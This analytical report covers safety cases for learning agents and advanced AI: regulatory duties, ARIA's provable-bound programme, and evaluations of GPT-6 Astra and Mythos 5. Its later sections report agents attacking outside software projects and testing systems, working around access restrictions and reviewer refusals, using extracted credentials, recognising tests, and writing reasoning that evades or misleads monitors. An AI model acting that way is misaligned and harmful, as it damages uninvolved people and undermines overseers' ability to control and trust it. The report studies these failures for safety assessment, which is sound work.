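AMLAS-RL evaluates an agent whose training has finished. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, consider agents that keep learning in use, so their test results can go out of date. Under their approach, a safety argument for such an agent has to show that the system is safe in its present configuration, that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards, and that when it cannot do so, it can move safely into a fail-safe state with limited functions. For the vehicle, that state might mean stopping outside the unsafe zones.

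Bragg and Habli also pay more attention to who decides what is acceptable. For example, the owner of the delivery vehicle gains from faster deliveries, while the staff who retrieve it bear much of the risk. They want the safety case to identify these people and consider how fairly the risks and benefits are shared. They also warn that strict limits on learning could prevent an agent from discovering a safer way to act.

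Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose SAFE-RL, a framework that replaces claims with 17 questions because they worry that people who set out to support a claim will look for evidence in its favour. Unlike AMLAS-RL, SAFE-RL has explicit goals for human oversight and for investigating failures afterwards. One question is whether the system highlights safety-critical factors for the person overseeing it.

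Asking developers questions does not guarantee good evidence, however. One developer, asked whether a drone system could detect unfamiliar situations, admitted they had no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some form of detection on board. The published table still marks this response with a tick.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. It sets no general limit on the probability of failure, so the developer still has to justify one. Three further duties bear on explanations and safety numbers:

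- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

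None of these articles prescribes an explanation method or a test of faithfulness. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed advice in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Its "learning assurance" covers data quality, control of the training process and evidence that the model works on new inputs. The guidance separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operation. But it covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later,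 so it offers no established route to approval for an agent trained that way.

The United States has not made explanations a general condition for approving medical AI. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that a substantial share of the AI-based devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved used models that people cannot interpret.

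## Advanced AI: a proposed probability bound and the tests run on GPT-6 Astra

Engineers can list the hazards of a delivery vehicle that drives around one site, but nobody can list every situation that might arise when a language model with no fixed task writes code, opens accounts and contacts strangers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of highly capable systems should still have to show quantitatively that their systems are safe, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, produced several numbers, but none of them is an upper limit on the probability that the model will cause harm.

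### A limit that holds for every starting condition

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the plan for a research programme on such guarantees at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Evaluators now typically give a model a finite set of questions, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and approve it if the rate is low enough. Dalrymple would prefer developers to deploy a system only if

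P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p for every C in I

where C is one set of starting conditions, I is the infinite family of plausible ones, and p is the limit.

The words "for every" make Dalrymple's condition much stricter than a limit on the average. The robot that always crashes from one small corner of the room can meet an average limit of 0.003, but it fails the condition for any p below 1.

Testing can hardly show that a system meets this condition, though it can easily reveal a violation. For a single starting condition, 299 clean runs support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for all of 100 starting conditions, a tester needs about 757 clean runs of each, or 75,700 in total. No number of runs can cover an infinite family of starting conditions unless the tester knows how they are related.

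Dalrymple and colleagues give other reasons for doubting tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention, which might suggest that it fails less than once per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles.) The failure rate could later rise if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. An advanced system might also recognise that it was being tested and behave differently.

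### World model, specification and verifier

One of the proposal's three parts is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It should include every future effect that bears on safety and, where possible, overestimate the uncertain ones. If the robot's wheels slip with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 at each pillar, the model can use 0.02, so the computed chance of a collision is an upper limit for any slip probability in that range.

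The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after collective deliberation. It could, for example, limit the number of accidents of a given size per year.

The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct as computation increases. An estimate is weaker because it may still be too low when the computation stops.

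Gross's platelet study has the same three parts on a small scale: a model of stock and demand, a query about running out, and the model checker Storm. But a person wrote that model, and it describes one blood bank. ARIA plans to use AI to do this work for much larger systems. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs. Further training would turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

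A separate, formally verified program would check each proof and reject faulty ones, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. The checker cannot detect errors in the world model, so the plan requires teams of people to audit the model, which must be written in a language they can read.

### Objections and replies

Dalrymple builds the programme around three objections, and gives each a demonstration that is meant to answer it:

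- Critics say that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. ARIA wants to build tools with which experts on power grids or epidemics, who may not be mathematicians, can write and refine such specifications.
- A system with a proven limit might perform too badly to compete. The programme aims to train a controller, in simulation, that has such a limit and also outperforms controllers without one.
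- Companies might use mainstream AI anyway. The programme aims to get at least one organisation to run a verified system in practice. Candidates include electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

The first reply is convincing for a power grid, where engineers already work with numerical limits on voltage and frequency. It is much less convincing for an agent that might deceive a programmer, because someone would have to define deception and model how the programmer would react. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest defining harm separately for each setting or using several specifications at once. Success in one narrow field would be useful, but it would not show that anyone could write a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

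Another objection is that the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, as with the learned simulators whose small errors add up over a run. Overestimating uncertain effects protects against this, but if the model has to allow for every way a person might respond to an email, the computed risk may be so high that no useful assistant passes.

ARIA revised its February 2024 plan after inviting comments. Version 1.1 moves the work on applications earlier so that the needs of future users can shape the tools. The first version called for sound bounds, but version 1.1 also allows estimates that become correct only in the limit, if they incorporate adversarial training. This change makes the goal easier to achieve but the resulting number less certain.

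### Attacks that nobody asked for

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Astra to reason in writing before it answers.

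The most informative outside test of Astra followed an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) recreates such situations in simulation. The agent receives a difficult security exercise, a list of the computers it may attack and, in most scenarios, a summary of earlier attempts that all failed. Internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Another language model simulates the result of every command, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the simulation. The researchers recorded how often the agent attempted a supply-chain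 attack, which here meant inserting malicious code into an outside software project that its target seemed to use.

The tests used a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers (filters that block harmful activity) switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

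Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for about 500 runs per model. Five runs of one scenario are not fully independent, since a scenario that leads the agent to misbehave once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, all five would end the same way and the test would contain only 100 independent results. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for both this case and full independence.

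| Model | Measured rate | Interval with 500 independent runs | Interval with 100 independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 25% to 33% | 21% to 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 4% to 9% | 3% to 13% |

The intervals do not overlap in either case, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar rates for the same evaluation, 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. Mythos 5 had the highest rate of the eight models, at 60%.

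A higher rate for Astra could reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack. Many runs ended because the agent could not create an account on the code-sharing site, so a more skilful but equally willing agent would complete more attacks.

### Why 29.2% is not a failure rate in use

The percentage depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. They wanted situations likely to produce this behaviour, which are very different from ordinary requests such as tidying a spreadsheet. To convert the figure into a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need to know how often similar situations arise. If one task in 1,000 resembled the test and Astra behaved the same way, about 3 tasks in 10,000 would lead to an attack. If only one task in 100,000 resembled the test, the rate would be about 3 in a million.

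Small changes to the test also had large effects. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," the number fell to 4 of 49. In an earlier, less realistic version of the evaluation, malicious actions had occurred at most 12% of the time, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

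Other features of the test could make its attack rate higher or lower than the rate in actual use. The test ran without the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, so attacks should be rarer with them on. But some runs reached the 200-turn limit before the agent had finished, and longer runs might have produced more attacks. When Astra asked for permission, it always received the same automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor could have refused. In the ten scenarios, Astra treated the automated reply as permission in 44% of runs.

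Astra may also have attacked because it had noticed the environment was simulated. In the later study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour dangerous, partly because Astra sometimes attacked a target after describing it as probably real. It also broke the limits of its task whether or not the target existed.

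Dalrymple's condition applies to the worst plausible starting condition rather than the average, and the accident at AISI suggests that scenarios like those tested are plausible. With 26 attacks in 50 runs, at least one of the ten scenarios very probably has an attack rate above 38%, so Astra without its filters would exceed any reasonable limit. But the test could not have shown that a model meets the condition, because five runs of a scenario without an attack are still consistent with an attack rate as high as 45% in that scenario.

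A safety case for Astra also cannot rely on the model being unable to carry out attacks. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. In December 2026, it announced that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs and the newer version in 12 out of 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models were instructed to attack, so the exercise measured what they can do rather than what they choose to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no security team to respond and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

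### Tests that rank the models the other way

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. This claim is based on results in the system card, where Astra did better than Sol, but Sol did better in AISI's test.

| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on an outside software project | Souly and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.2% |
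| Attacked the testing system to get a planted answer | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |

The second row comes from a test much like AISI's. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard security exercises and planted a second answer in a part of the testing system that was outside the task. Sol often attacked that part, while Astra never did. Both tests measure whether an agent that is stuck will break into something it should leave alone, but the shortcut is inside the testing system in OpenAI's test and on the internet in AISI's.

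OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, but it did not design training exercises to match this test. Astra may have learned to leave testing systems alone without learning the same restraint towards outside projects. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on this test does not show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority. A developer who had run only one of the two tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, which supports Dalrymple's complaint about finite sets of questions.

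A low attack rate can also mean that a model recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's more recent models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Estimating misbehaviour that rarely happens

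OpenAI also tried to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work. It simulated Astra's use on coding tasks from its own employees and had the results labelled for misconduct and scored for severity. These tasks represent normal use, at least within OpenAI, so this method comes closer to measuring the rate of misconduct in deployment than a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

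According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service's login details and used them to read messages on Slack.

Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 1,100. A company running 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags. The sample is large enough to measure misconduct at this frequency, but it would probably miss anything that happens once in a million tasks.

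OpenAI regards the result as an extra signal about internal use, because outside customers give the model different work. The natural way to validate the method would be to compare its forecasts with what happens after release. OpenAI already monitored internal use and now also monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, so it should have the data to do this.

The LessWrong post points out that flags at severity 1 and 2 were almost as common for Astra as for Sol. It argues that this pattern fits training that suppresses particular kinds of misconduct without correcting their cause, and is hard to explain otherwise. But training a model to take more care when the stakes are higher would produce the same pattern.

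### Written reasoning as an explanation

The labels in this simulation came from judging Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. If a model misbehaves as often as before but writes less about it, it will get fewer flags.

Researchers can measure how useful such reasoning is for monitoring by giving a monitor runs with known outcomes and counting how many harmful runs it catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where it was instructed to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from such tests, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

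This decline probably does not fully explain the drop from 73 flags to 34. If both models misbehaved equally often, the labelling must have caught less than half the share of Astra's misconduct that it caught of Sol's. But a smaller loss of visibility could explain part of the drop, and OpenAI's figures do not show how much.

Even the reasons a model openly writes down may not determine its action. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this with Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software maintainer during the July accident while stating that the maintainer was simulated. If this belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

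The researchers restarted the task in simulation from the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. It attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack.

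Changing the evidence for the stated belief changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, so the belief was a poor explanation of the attack. An explicit prohibition worked much better, as it had with Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they do not know enough about the training to confirm it. They left Astra out of the experiment because it so often believed that its surroundings were simulated.

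They also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue.

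Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a human reader. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the July accident without the chain of thought.

A monitor can reduce the problem by checking the model's reasons against the facts. In one run, Astra argued that a file's fingerprint (a string of characters computed from its contents) must be fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but Souly and colleagues counted 64.
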